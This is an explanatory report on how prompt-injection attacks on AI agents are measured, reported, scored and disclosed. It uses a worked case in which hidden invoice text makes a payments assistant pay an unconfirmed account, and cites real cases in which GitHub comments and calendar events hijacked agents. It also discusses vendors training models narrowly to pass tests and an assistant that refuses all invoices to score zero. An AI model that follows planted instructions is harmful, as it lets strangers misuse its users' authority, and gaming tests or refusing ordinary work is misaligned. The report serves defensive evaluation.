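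They also ran their own experiment, collecting 49 answers per prompt at every setting. When they counted one answer per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting. When they counted the best of 49, it rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. In another test, they repeated each unmodified prompt 50 times on a small version of Llama 2 and succeeded with 83% of the prompts. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreak methods on that model, with about 50 tries each, and the best scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of a jailbreak method's score may come from repetition.

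If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in the bound for a clean result. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In a test with many tasks, the tester applies the formula to each task separately and then averages the results. Applying it to the average *p* gives the wrong answer if some tasks are harder to attack than others. For example, two products can both average a 2% failure rate across 50 tasks if product A fails 2% of the time on each task, while product B always fails on one task and never on the rest.

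| Tries per task | Tasks on which A fails at least once | Tasks on which B fails at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A's seller would prefer to publish the first row, while B's seller would prefer the last. A fraudster who can keep sending emails will eventually succeed at almost any attack on A. B is the better purchase if the firm can do without the one task B does badly on, but a very bad one if that task is paying invoices.

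The ranking of two products can depend on whether a buyer counts successful attempts or the scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a computer-use test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with its written reasoning turned off, compared with 2.50% against Claude Fable 5 with reasoning on. But attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only four scenarios, while those on Fable 5 succeeded in six.

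Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Readers usually can't correct the figures unless the testers kept very detailed records. A vendor could avoid this by publishing the number of attempts and successes for every task, which would let buyers calculate whichever rate they need.

### When the judge is wrong

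Two products can have the same true success rate and still get different scores if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

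Suppose 10% of attacks on each of two assistants succeed, and the judge recognizes 90% of those successes. It also wrongly counts some failed attacks as successes: 1% of those on the first assistant and 6% of those on the second. The measured success rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 1% × 90% = 9.9% for the first and 0.9 × 10% + 6% × 90% = 14.4% for the second. A buyer would wrongly conclude that attacks hijack the second assistant about 45% more often.

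The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because most of the judge's errors are false alarms on one system and missed successes on the other. They also cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. A judge could make the same kind of error with an invoice assistant that quotes a planted instruction to warn its user.

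False positives matter more as products improve. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, and a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks but wrongly counts 1% of failed ones as successes. The measured success rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Repeated tries make this worse. If a judge wrongly counts one failed try in a thousand as a success, a product that nobody can hijack will appear to be hijacked on 18% of tasks after 200 tries at each (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18).

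Testers can correct for these errors if they know how large they are. People check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product, then the testers rearrange the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second assistant, this gives (14.4% − 6%) / (90% − 6%) = 10%, the true rate. The correction is unreliable when the measured rate is close to the FPR, because a small error in the FPR can then account for the whole result.

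Agents are easier to judge than chat models in one respect, because software can check whether an agent took a harmful action, such as transferring money. Anthropic uses a program of this kind to score attacks on its browser agent. Such checks should produce few false positives, but they miss any harm they weren't written to find.

### What the vendors reported in 2026

In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate success rates for prompt injection attacks by setting, number of tries and safeguards. VentureBeat contrasted this with the years when nobody had quantified the risk. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing results from a shared benchmark run by Gray Swan, which reuses attacks from its public competitions that worked on several models.

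In the table below, the Claude and Gemini results come from Anthropic, and the GPT-6 Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, and GPT-Red is OpenAI's. Injection probes are programs that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Product | Attacker | Tasks | Tries per task | Safeguards | Judge | Result |
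| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 competition attacks | 37 scenarios: coding, tool use, computer use | 15 | General filters on, injection probes off | Gray Swan | 1.0% of scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 competition attacks | Coding, tool use, computer use | 15 | On | Gray Swan | 8.5% of scenarios |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The benchmark's attacks, as run for Anthropic | Coding, tool use, computer use | 15 | Whatever the public service includes | Gray Swan | 9.2% of scenarios |
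| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, stronger version | 40 coding scenarios | 200 | Injection probes off, then on | Gray Swan | 38 of 40, then 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks first written against Opus 4.7 | 110 browser scenarios | 10 | None specific to injection, then full | A program that checks the outcome | 10 of 110, then none |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Attacks hidden in outside content | 1 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.21% of tries |

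These figures are already out of date for buyers. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

The first three rows are the best basis for comparing vendors, because the tester, the number of tries and almost all the attacks are the same. The safeguards differ, but that probably doesn't explain Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on while Anthropic left its injection probes off. Fable 5.1's score is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a repeat could plausibly produce two or eight. Even with eight, it would still be well ahead of Astra on these attacks.

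Such an average also hides differences between settings. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries in 4.1% of the computer-use scenarios, 0.3% of the coding scenarios and none of the tool-use scenarios. The firm's invoice assistant calls mail and payment tools, so the tool-use result is the most relevant to it. Gray Swan also tested Qwen 3.8, but not on computer use. If computer use is Qwen's weakest setting too, leaving it out makes Qwen's average look better than it should.

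The vendors' other figures can't be added to the same ranking. Google's result for Gemini 3.8 Flash came from an adaptive attacker with 150 tries per scenario, while Reflection AI's result for Beam came from one fixed message. Even two figures for the same model may not be comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a 3.77% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the same model failed in 27.0% of scenarios within 15 tries. The repeated-try formula can't convert one figure into the other, because it assumes that the tasks and attacks stay the same and that every task is equally easy to attack. Applied to 3.77%, it gives 44% after 15 tries.

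### One vendor, three rankings

Anthropic's own results show how much a ranking depends on the test. All three models in the table below used written reasoning, and the injection probes were off.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared benchmark, scenarios lost within 15 tries | 1.0% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Older Shade, coding, successful tries | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% |
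| Stronger Shade, coding, successful tries | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% |

Opus 5 ranks second on the benchmark, first against the older version of Shade, and last against the stronger version. Part of the reason is that when a safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk in a request to Fable 5.1, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

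Counting the fallback model's failures is still fair, because customers will encounter them too. But the invoice assistant would rarely handle material that looks like hacking, so it would fall back to Opus 4.8 less often than a coding agent does. The coding results may therefore be a poor guide for an accounts department. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, those results estimate a success rate for a different set of goals.

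### A ranking of 100 agents

Some buyers may prefer a simple ranking, such as the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which scored 100 agents for its second-quarter 2026 edition. Tech Times reported on it in *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), claiming in the headline that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document.

AIRQ scored each agent on its attack surface (how many ways an attacker can reach it), its blast radius (how much damage it could do if hijacked) and its defences. Its 11% figure is the share of agents in a group called "Fortified Leaders", which have a large attack surface and correspondingly strong defences, so it isn't a survival rate. A calendar assistant that reads nothing from outsiders has a small attack surface, so it would fall outside this group even if no document could hijack it.

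The scores can still help a buyer decide what to examine first. Coding and computer-use agents scored worst because they read untrusted material, have broad access and have the weakest defences. But a list of an agent's defences doesn't show how well they work. With injection probes on in both cases, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 34% of its tries against Claude Fable 5 and 13% against Fable 5.1. A general ranking also can't account for each customer's settings. The invoice assistant's blast radius, for example, depends heavily on the firm's $500 approval limit and on whether the firm adds a daily cap.

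Tech Times also mentions BeSafe-Bench, a test in which none of 13 agents completed even 40% of its tasks while respecting every safety constraint. An agent can lose points on this test either by causing harm or by failing at ordinary work, and the score doesn't separate the two. An attack success rate doesn't count ordinary work at all, so an assistant that refuses to open any invoice would score a perfect 0%. Vendors should therefore also publish the share of ordinary tasks that the product completes with the same safeguards on.

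### Four routes to a fair comparison

The most direct way to compare two vendors' results is to use a shared benchmark, since every product faces the same tasks and attacks. According to Anthropic, attacks on most of the other companies' leading models succeeded within 15 tries in between 24% and 53% of the scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark. Small differences in method can't explain a gap that wide. But a shared benchmark has the weaknesses of any fixed set of tests. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models did so well on them. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 0.3% of the coding scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the Shade test, an attacker that had practised on the 40 test scenarios and had 200 tries at each succeeded in nearly all of them.

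A shared protocol would standardize how vendors test and report, but not which attacks they use. For example, every vendor might report results at 1, 10 and 100 tries, with safeguards on and off, using the same definition of a successful attack. Each could still choose tasks that suit its product, since an invoice assistant and a coding agent do such different work. Buyers would understand each figure better but still couldn't rank the products, because one vendor's tests might be harder than another's. A protocol is more useful for comparing successive versions of one product on the same tasks.

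A difficulty scale could help where the attacks differ, as the Phish Scale does for simulated phishing emails. Testers might run every attack on the same ten reference models and record how many it succeeds against. A vendor could then report separate results for attacks that succeed against one or two of the models and those that succeed against nine or ten. Attacks transferred between models in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, which is some evidence that an attack's strength carries over from one model to another. But Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 against the older version of Shade and worse against the stronger version, and no single strength score for each attacker could predict both results. Testers would also need to replace the reference models regularly.

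Using one tester for every product removes differences in skill and judging, but that tester's mistakes can then affect every product's results. Gray Swan found that it had mislabeled some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards. It had marked runs of several Claude models as "without thinking", although a changed default setting had left their written reasoning on. A single tester may also know one vendor's products better than another's. Gray Swan trained the older version of the Shade attacker against earlier Claude models, so a comparison using it could be unfair to Claude.

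The 400-person firm can combine these routes on a small scale by hiring one testing company to attack both assistants before it buys. The testers would give each assistant the same invented mailboxes, permissions and payment limit, and draw attacks at random from one pool. They would also spend equal time adapting attacks to each product, since attacks written for one would make the other look safer than it is. They need to run enough attacks to show a difference. If the true success rates are 2% and 9%, 50 attacks on each assistant would produce about one success against the first and four or five against the second, a gap that could easily be luck. With 300 attacks on each, the expected results are six and 27.

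### Vendors that train for the test

The usual objection to a shared test is that vendors will train their models to pass it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the paper behind Gray Swan's benchmark, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so these companies have every chance to learn how the benchmark works. Training on known attacks is acceptable if it also makes the product resist new ones, but it's a problem if the model learns to recognize little besides the test's attacks.

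Testers can hold some attacks back to check whether a model resists only the kinds it was trained on. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. If a model resists the familiar attacker but not the held-out one, its developers have probably trained it too narrowly. Publishing the two results separately would let buyers see the gap. The held-out attacks should also come from a different team, because a model trained on hundreds of one company's attacks may learn that company's style.

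Outsiders can't check secret tests for mistakes like the dating-app prompt. One solution is to replace the tasks regularly and publish the retired ones. Gray Swan already updates its benchmark with attacks from new competitions. These updates can also make comparisons unfair, because models attacked in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in it. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the competitions didn't target. Leaving out the older models also allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

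New tasks make it harder to compare this year's result with last year's, so testers need to run at least one old product on the new test. Gray Swan did this with the stronger version of the Shade attacker, which succeeded in 86.87% of its tries against Fable 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The older version had succeeded in only 9.70% of its tries against Fable 5. Without the 86.87% figure, a buyer would think that Fable 5.1 was about six times as vulnerable as Fable 5.

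## What should the report say, and who should see it?

Suppose the 400-person firm buys one of the two assistants, and its testers then find that a planted invoice can make it pay a stranger. The seller's engineers will need the testers' report to repeat the attack, and the firm will need it to decide how urgently to act. If the testers write only that the assistant is "vulnerable to prompt injection", neither the engineers nor the firm will have the information they need.

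### One finding, filled in

The table lists the fields a finding needs, with an invented example for the planted invoice. The example is set in the staging copy from the firm's one-page scope.

| Field | Why readers need it | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version | An update can remove a flaw or bring it back | Staging copy, 12 April 2027; provider's release of 1 March; system prompt version 14; payments below $500 without approval; mail and injection filters on |
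| Attacker's access | It shows who could do this | An outsider who can send email and practise on a private copy |
| Effort spent | More criminals can afford an afternoon than a year | One tester, five hours, 12 drafts |
| Attempts that failed | They show which defences work | The mail filter stopped four drafts, and the assistant ignored seven |
| Success frequency | The same email can work on one run and fail on the next | The twelfth draft caused a payment in 9 of 50 fresh runs (18%; 95% confidence interval about 10% to 31%) |
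| Judge | A faulty judge can invent successes or miss them | A script compared each payee's account with the confirmed list. A tester read all 50 logs and found no errors. |
| Harm reached | "Hijacked" could mean a rude reply or a theft | An order to pay $480 to an unconfirmed account. In 14 runs, including those nine, the assistant also saved the false account number. |
| Severity | The firm has to decide what to repair first | CVSS 8.3 and AIVSS 7.7, both "High" |
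| Fix | Someone has to act on the finding | Seller: block payments to accounts outside the confirmed supplier list. Firm: switch off payments to new accounts until then. |
| Retest | A repair may stop only the old wording | 20 May 2027: no payments in 300 runs of the same email, or in 300 runs of six new ones |

Testers should choose the email first, then count its successes in fresh runs. If all 12 drafts worked 18% of the time, and testers instead ran each draft five times and reported the best result, that draft would succeed at least twice about 95% of the time, for a reported rate of 40% or more.

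In five runs, the assistant saved the false account number but didn't pay. Those runs aren't failures under the scope, but they belong in the report because the false number stays in the assistant's memory.

Readers often don't learn how reliable a judge is. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of how far raters agreed beyond chance. Several popular benchmarks use one fixed rule in a program as the only judge, so there is no second judgment to compare it with. In the planted-invoice test, the tester who read the 50 logs provided that comparison.

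### Templates that already exist

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a template with most of these fields. Its nine elements are the threat model, the operational objective, the attacker's entry point, the attack scenario, the behaviour it caused, how that behaviour broke the objective, evidence that the attack is repeatable, the impact, and the remedy. The template links an attack to a harm well, but it has no separate entry for the testers' effort, the judge, failed attacks or a retest.

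The same researchers want the report to explain how an assistant's output influenced anyone involved. For a payment of $500 or more, the report would record what the approving manager saw. The researchers also group possible fixes by where they act, which helps because defenders can stop a planted invoice at several points. The seller could strip hidden text before the model reads it, or block payments to unconfirmed accounts after the model has been fooled. The firm could keep its call-back rule as an independent check on both.

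The forms that vendors and incident databases give outsiders vary much more. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the reporter accessed it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

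Volunteers are more likely to finish a short form, but the recipient may then have to write back for missing details. Keeping the form short matters less for hired testers, since their client is paying for the details. The firm could use the template from Allahbakhsh and colleagues and add rows for the details it leaves out.

### Scoring the severity

Most of the security industry rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The rater answers 11 questions. Some concern the attack, such as whether it works over a network and whether the attacker needs an account. The others concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions remain correct) and availability, both in the flawed system and in other systems it can reach. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "Medium", 7.0 to 8.9 are "High", and 9.0 or above are "Critical".

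*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a Google protocol for payments by agents, scores the severity of an attack similar to the planted invoice, in which an attacker's text misleads the agent before it prepares a payment. The attack works over a network, needs no account, and requires the user only to use the agent normally. The damage to integrity is rated high both inside and outside the agent. These ratings give a score of 8.3. The planted invoice would get the same ratings if the firm regards a wrong payment as serious, but a rater who thought $480 trivial would give it a lower starting score.

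OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds an allowance for what an agent's abilities could do to make the flaw worse. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March, and the security company Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026. The rater gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten features, then calculates:

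uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten scores / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it exists only in theory.

The invoice assistant gets a full point for acting without approval, taking orders in ordinary language, using a lot of context, behaving unpredictably and keeping a long-term memory. It gets half a point for its tools, because the payment tool has a limit, and half for logs that only partly explain its decisions. It gets nothing for the other three features, because it doesn't switch identities, work with other agents or modify itself. The total is 6, so the uplift is 1.7 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.99. The final score depends on how well the testers think the existing defences work.

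| Existing defences | Mitigation factor | AIVSS | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent or weak | 1.00 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.7 | High |
| Strong and proven | 0.67 | 6.2 | Medium |

The sample report uses the middle row because the mail filter stopped four drafts but not the twelfth. The choice of row can move the result across three bands, whereas changing any one of the ten feature scores by half a point would move it by less than 0.1. The 0.67 is also a minimum, which OWASP calls provisional, so even strong defences can't bring this flaw's score below 6.2.

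A second weakness is that the uplift bunches scores near the top of the scale. In OWASP's own ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover every band from "Low" to "Critical". After the uplift, with no allowance for defences, all ten score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are "Critical". OWASP chose these examples to illustrate its core risks, so they should be serious, but the scores would give a firm with ten such findings little help in deciding which to fix first. OWASP also advises against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band.

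Neither system has a place for the measured success rate. In AIVSS, unpredictable behaviour raises the score, so an attack that works every time on a predictable agent can score slightly lower than one that works occasionally on an erratic agent. The report therefore has to give the success rate, 9 in 50, separately.

The report also has to say which version of the scoring system it used. *Beyond the Mandate* used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score with the sum of the ten features. The misleading-text attack scored 7.2, or "High", under that version. Putting the same numbers into the version 0.8 formula gives 9.4, or "Critical", although the two versions define the ten features slightly differently.

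There is some evidence that people can apply such a scale consistently. For *Beyond the Mandate*, eight specialists from universities and industry each rated 15 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original rater's. But all the raters assumed that no defences were in place, so the study didn't test whether they would agree about threats to a defended system, which is the judgement that matters most for the planted invoice.

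Another approach is to rate what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tests such a scale with three leading models as judges. Each model matched the reference rating more than 85% of the time. But all three underrated every attack in which a later step made an earlier one worse, because they scored only the worst single action. Such a judge might record the $480 payment but miss the saved account number, so a person should rate any attack with several steps.

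### What each reader should get

| Reader | Receives | Does not receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The client | The full report, with attack texts, logs and failed attempts | The names of managers who approved false payments |
| Affected vendors | The findings they could help to fix, with the exact attack text, settings, tool calls and number of trials | The client's mail and supplier list, or unrelated findings about other vendors |
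| The public | The product and versions, the kind of attack, its success rate, the effort it took, its severity, and what users can do | Attack text that still works on products in use, and the client's name unless the client agrees |

Testers normally promise to keep a client's results confidential. The contract has to make an exception for flaws in a vendor's product (the second row), or the vendor's other customers could remain exposed to an attack that one firm paid to discover.

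Withholding the text of an attack delays attackers less when the target is an agent than when it is ordinary software. OWASP points out that an attack in plain language needs no compiling, and that an attacker's own AI system can turn a description into a working attack. For example, the description "hidden text announcing new bank details" reveals most of the attack in the planted invoice. A public report can still leave out the wording that made the twelfth draft work when the other 11 failed.

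Secrecy also prevents other firms from testing their own assistants against the text. The testers could share it privately with defenders they have vetted. They should publish it once it fails on every product known to be affected. They should also consider publishing early if criminals are already using the text widely, since by then the people who lack it are mostly defenders.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

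Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing after an agreed time. The testers first repeat the attack and collect only the evidence they need to prove it. They then look for the vendor's security contact. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors they studied had no public channel for such reports. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can help find the right person.

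The vendor acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the attack, and decides whether it counts as a vulnerability and how serious it is. The two sides then agree on an embargo, a period during which neither publishes. The CERT Coordination Center has usually limited this period to 45 days, while Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90.

During the embargo, the vendor writes a fix and the testers try to bypass it. The vendor then releases the fix, and both sides publish warnings, often with a shared reference number so customers can tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw. Customers who run the software themselves still have to install the fix. If the vendor stops replying or misses the deadline, the testers may publish anyway, which gives vendors a reason to keep to the schedule.

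### When the vendor can't see the flaw

An engineer who tries the planted invoice once has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and five tries will all fail 37% of the time (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37). The testers should state in their report that the engineer needs 16 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work, and they should ask the vendor to run those tries on the version they tested.

Piao and colleagues found that five vendors' policies excluded flaws that the vendor couldn't reproduce reliably. Eight excluded AI flaws with no clear security impact, seven excluded behaviour that they considered normal for a model, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said that they couldn't patch the problem. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, compared with 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks.

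A well-written finding can answer some of these objections in advance. Stating the success rate and number of trials addresses reproducibility, and a payment to a stranger is a clear impact. Some policies accept a flaw only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, and the planted invoice meets that condition too. But a report cannot settle whether the behaviour is normal.

### A flaw in three companies' products

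A 2025 attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University called it "Comment and Control". The attacker writes instructions in a comment or title on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and an agent helping with the review reads and follows them.

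BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a secondary account, gives a timeline of the three disclosures.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | Fix and a $100 reward on 25 November |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 reward on 20 January 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | Reopened the report, fixed the flaw and paid $500 by 4 March |

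Anthropic treated the report as valid and had a fix in 39 days, but GitHub didn't get a report until 75 days after that fix. In the meantime, anyone who had worked out what Anthropic changed could have tried the same trick on Copilot. Guan may not have known earlier that it worked there, but the usual process, with one finder, one vendor and one date, left nobody responsible for checking similar products.

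The three vendors also couldn't repair the shared cause, which is that models don't reliably separate data from instructions. A fix can close one route or limit what a hijacked agent can do. BestHub recommends strict lists of permitted tools and network destinations, because an attacker can get around a ban on particular commands.

When a flaw has no complete fix, the most useful time to end the embargo is when customers can protect themselves, for example by switching off payments to new accounts. The public report should then describe the flaw as contained, and the testers should keep the attack text for future tests.

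### A flaw that Anthropic declined to fix

In early 2026, the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use a calendar event to take over a computer through Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Claude use programs on the user's machine. In LayerX's example, a user asks Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". One event contains an attacker's instructions, and Claude runs them as code. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, LayerX's report, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10, the maximum.

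Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model" and describing the feature as a tool for local development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic has a reasonable point, because users choose to install these extensions and give them access. LayerX's score also measures only how bad a successful attack would be, not how often attacks succeed or how many users have a vulnerable combination of extensions.

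But a user who lets Claude run programs has not agreed to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation run them too. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* quotes LayerX's Roy Paz as saying that "a calendar event should never be able to compromise an endpoint", meaning a user's computer. His argument is stronger because this is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which Claude uses the user's authority to follow a stranger's instructions.

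The case also shows how a flaw can end up with no clear owner. The calendar delivered an event, Claude chose a tool, and the extension ran the code it received. Each vendor could say that its part worked as designed. Responsibility for the planted invoice is divided in the same way. The model follows the hidden text, the seller's software passes that text to the model and has no check on new accounts, and the firm allows payments below $500 without approval.

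Testers can change one part of the product at a time to learn who can stop an attack. If the attack still works after they switch models, changing providers won't protect the firm. If a check on new accounts stops it with every model, the seller can probably fix it fastest. The testers should send the finding to everyone who could stop the attack, without waiting for agreement on who is at fault. If a vendor refuses to act, the public report should quote the vendor's reason and tell users how to protect themselves.

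### One report for many vendors

Longpre and a different group of colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. As Majumdar and colleagues describe it, researchers would report flaws in a standard format, and a disclosure centre would pass each report on to everyone who needs it. Each organization would subscribe to tags, so Meta might follow "Llama 3.3" while a government agency followed every flaw that affects cybersecurity. The proposal also includes rules for researchers and a safe harbour for those who comply.

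FLARE-AI, which Longpre and others presented in June 2026, puts much of the reporting half into practice. It is an open-source form that produces reports other organizations' software can read. The reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves images of child sexual abuse. For the planted invoice, the answers are no, yes and no. The form then shows only the relevant fields. Six are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to about 30.

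The form also suggests where to send the report. If the reporter names a model, the system lists its developer, suitable security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them. In the Comment and Control case, one submission could have reached all three vendors on the same day if the finder had suspected all three products. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that would attract thieves.

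*FLARE-AI* reports that several organizations have committed to connect to its system. Longpre and colleagues developed the system with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. But the paper offers no evidence yet that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system also can't make a vendor respond to a report, share it with a competitor or accept that a flaw is its own. The survey behind the system found little sign that AI developers share reports with rivals, even when the rivals' models could have the same weakness.

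Wider sharing also makes the embargo harder to manage. Of the 12 existing forms, only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Every recipient needs that information, because one vendor's early announcement ends the embargo for all of them.

### How long to keep quiet

A long embargo gives vendors time to write a good fix, but it also allows more time for someone to leak the flaw or find it independently. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each vendor has a 0.1% chance of leaking each day. With one vendor and a 90-day embargo, the chance of a leak is about 9%. With five vendors it is 36%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers it to 14%. The daily figure is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but a flaw that affects five vendors needs a shorter embargo or tighter control of the information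 than a flaw that affects one.

Suppose news of the planted invoice leaks on day 40 of a 90-day embargo, before the seller has a fix. Supporters of short embargoes can argue that a 30-day limit would have pushed the seller to finish sooner. Supporters of longer ones can reply that if the seller needs 60 days, a 30-day limit would have meant publication with no fix or a hurried one, even without a leak.

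The seller should plan for a leak, however long the embargo is. Until the fix arrives, customers can protect themselves by switching off payments to new accounts, so the seller should have that instruction ready to send to all of them from the first day.

Embargoes can be shorter for many agents than for software that people run on their own machines, because a seller that runs its assistant online can update every customer at once instead of waiting for each one to install the fix. For the planted invoice, the testers might allow 30 days to add a check on new accounts and 90 for deeper changes to the model or software. They would publish a warning immediately if the attack leaked or a criminal used it.

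### Findings that readers cannot check

Sometimes evidence stays secret even after the report is published. When Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, it published one transcript and withheld others to protect those organizations. Readers can check the company's account of that one run, but they have to trust the company about the rest. Protecting the victims is a good reason to withhold transcripts, but Anthropic was judging its own models, so readers can't rule out that withholding them also served the company's interests.

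A redacted report on an agent should therefore state who removed material, what kind of material it was and why they removed it. The testers should also state whether the published evidence alone would have led them to the same conclusion. For the planted invoice, the seller could reasonably ask the testers to remove the wording of the email, but not the version, the 9 successes in 50 runs, the judge or the retest. A second testing company could then read the full email in confidence, repeat the 50 runs and publish its own count of successes.

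## Who should set the standard and check the testers?

A second testing company's count is useful only if the company is competent and honest, and the 400-person firm would struggle to judge either. Conventional security testing has exams for individual testers and accreditation for the companies that employ them, which help buyers judge. Regulators also supervise some tests of banks from start to finish.

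### Exams and accredited companies

The OSCP, an exam from the training company OffSec, gives candidates just under 24 hours to break into practice machines and another 24 to write a report. Passing it shows technical skill, but not how carefully a tester will handle a client's confidential data. CREST, a nonprofit founded in Britain in 2006, sets its own exams and also checks how companies run tests, protect clients' data and handle complaints before accrediting them. Accredited companies must also accept a code of conduct, which gives clients a way to complain without going to court.

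Exams can leak. In August 2020, the technology news site The Register reported that folders of notes on CREST's exams had appeared on GitHub. NCC Group, a large British testing company, confirmed that some of its internal training material had leaked.

A bigger weakness is that accreditation covers the company, not the individual job. A client who needs a report only to satisfy an insurer or a large customer has a strong incentive to buy the cheapest one. An accredited company can sell that client a two-day test without breaking any rule, as long as the report is truthful about what the testers did. Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar concern about AI, where people in the field disagree about the scope of red-teaming and how to assess it, and some exercises may be more for show than for protection.

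British regulators tackled this problem for banks in 2014 with CBEST, a scheme in which the regulator takes part in the test and accredited companies carry out the attack. The EU's version is TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed it and published it in May 2018, according to the Maltese regulator MFSA's guide to the scheme, *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025).

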